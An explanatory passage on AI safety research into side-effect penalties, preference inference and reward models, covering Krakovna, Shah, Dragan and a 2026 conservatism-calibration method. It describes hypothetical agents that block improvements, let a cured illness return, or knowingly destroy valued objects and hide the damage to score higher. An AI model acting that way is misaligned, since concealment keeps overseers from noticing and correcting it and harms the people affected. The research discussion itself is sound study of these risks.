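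Some penalties also give an agent a reason to block improvements. The incentive that led the agent in the sushi restaurant to take away a customer's dinner could lead a more capable agent to stop people building the hospital. With the inaction baseline, an agent rewarded for curing a patient would afterwards have a reason to let the illness return. Stepwise inaction removes both incentives, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains as well as losses can still discourage desirable changes. For instance, a robot that repaired a jammed door would be penalized for every room it opened. Penalizing only losses would avoid this but protect the off-switch less well.

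A robot that infers from the state of the world that it should pick apples is useful if Alice wants apples today, but it might also pick them when she has asked for something else. Shah and colleagues doubt whether learning tasks this way is desirable at all. They suggest separating the conditions to preserve from the tasks to do, or having the robot tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

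### What language models already know about vases

Dragan, who also worked on inferring preferences from the state of the world, used to worry about a robot that is told to clean a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. A house of cards is even stronger evidence of what someone cares about than an intact vase, because neglect almost never produces one. If the probability of finding it is 0.5 when someone cares about it and 0.001 when nobody does, finding it raises the probability that someone cares from 50% to 99.8%. Around 2015 she didn't know how a robot could acquire the common sense to recognize this. In her October 2024 talk she said that Google's Gemini, when told about the room and the instruction, infers that the person probably cares about the house of cards.

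Her worry had therefore moved from what a model knows to what its training rewards. Developers train a reward model on human feedback, including the raters' errors, rather than extracting the model's knowledge of what people want and making that the goal. A system could then correctly predict that its owner would object to losing the house of cards and still clear it away, because the reward model gives a tidy floor a high score.

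Dragan called asking the model itself what people want a promising direction, but gave an example of why it wasn't yet reliable. A model was asked whether to make people merely believe they were happy if actually improving their lives would cost too much. Its answer was no when it had to give a yes or no and then explain, but yes when it had to give only a yes or no. This single example from 2024 concerns an unusual moral question, and it doesn't establish how often models contradict themselves about household objects. It does illustrate a problem with using a model's answers as a goal, since a designer would have to decide which answer to optimise.

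She also argued that a system with this knowledge and the wrong goal is more dangerous than an ignorant one. A system that doesn't realise people would object has no reason to hide what it is doing, so they have many chances to correct it. A system that knows they would object can score higher by concealing the damage. She suggested training systems to ask for oversight before consequential decisions, which is close to what Krasheninnikov and colleagues' agent does when it pauses.

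Researchers have begun to apply work on side effects to language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty by replacing the auxiliary goals, whose optimal values are impractical to compute, with scores from overseers such as smaller language models. The penalty measures how much those scores differ between a proposed action and a cautious default. It gets stronger after each harmful outcome and weaker after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the measured rates closely matched the targets. But this adjustment requires someone to recognise the harm, and it comes after the action, so it offers little protection against a first mistake that nobody can undo.
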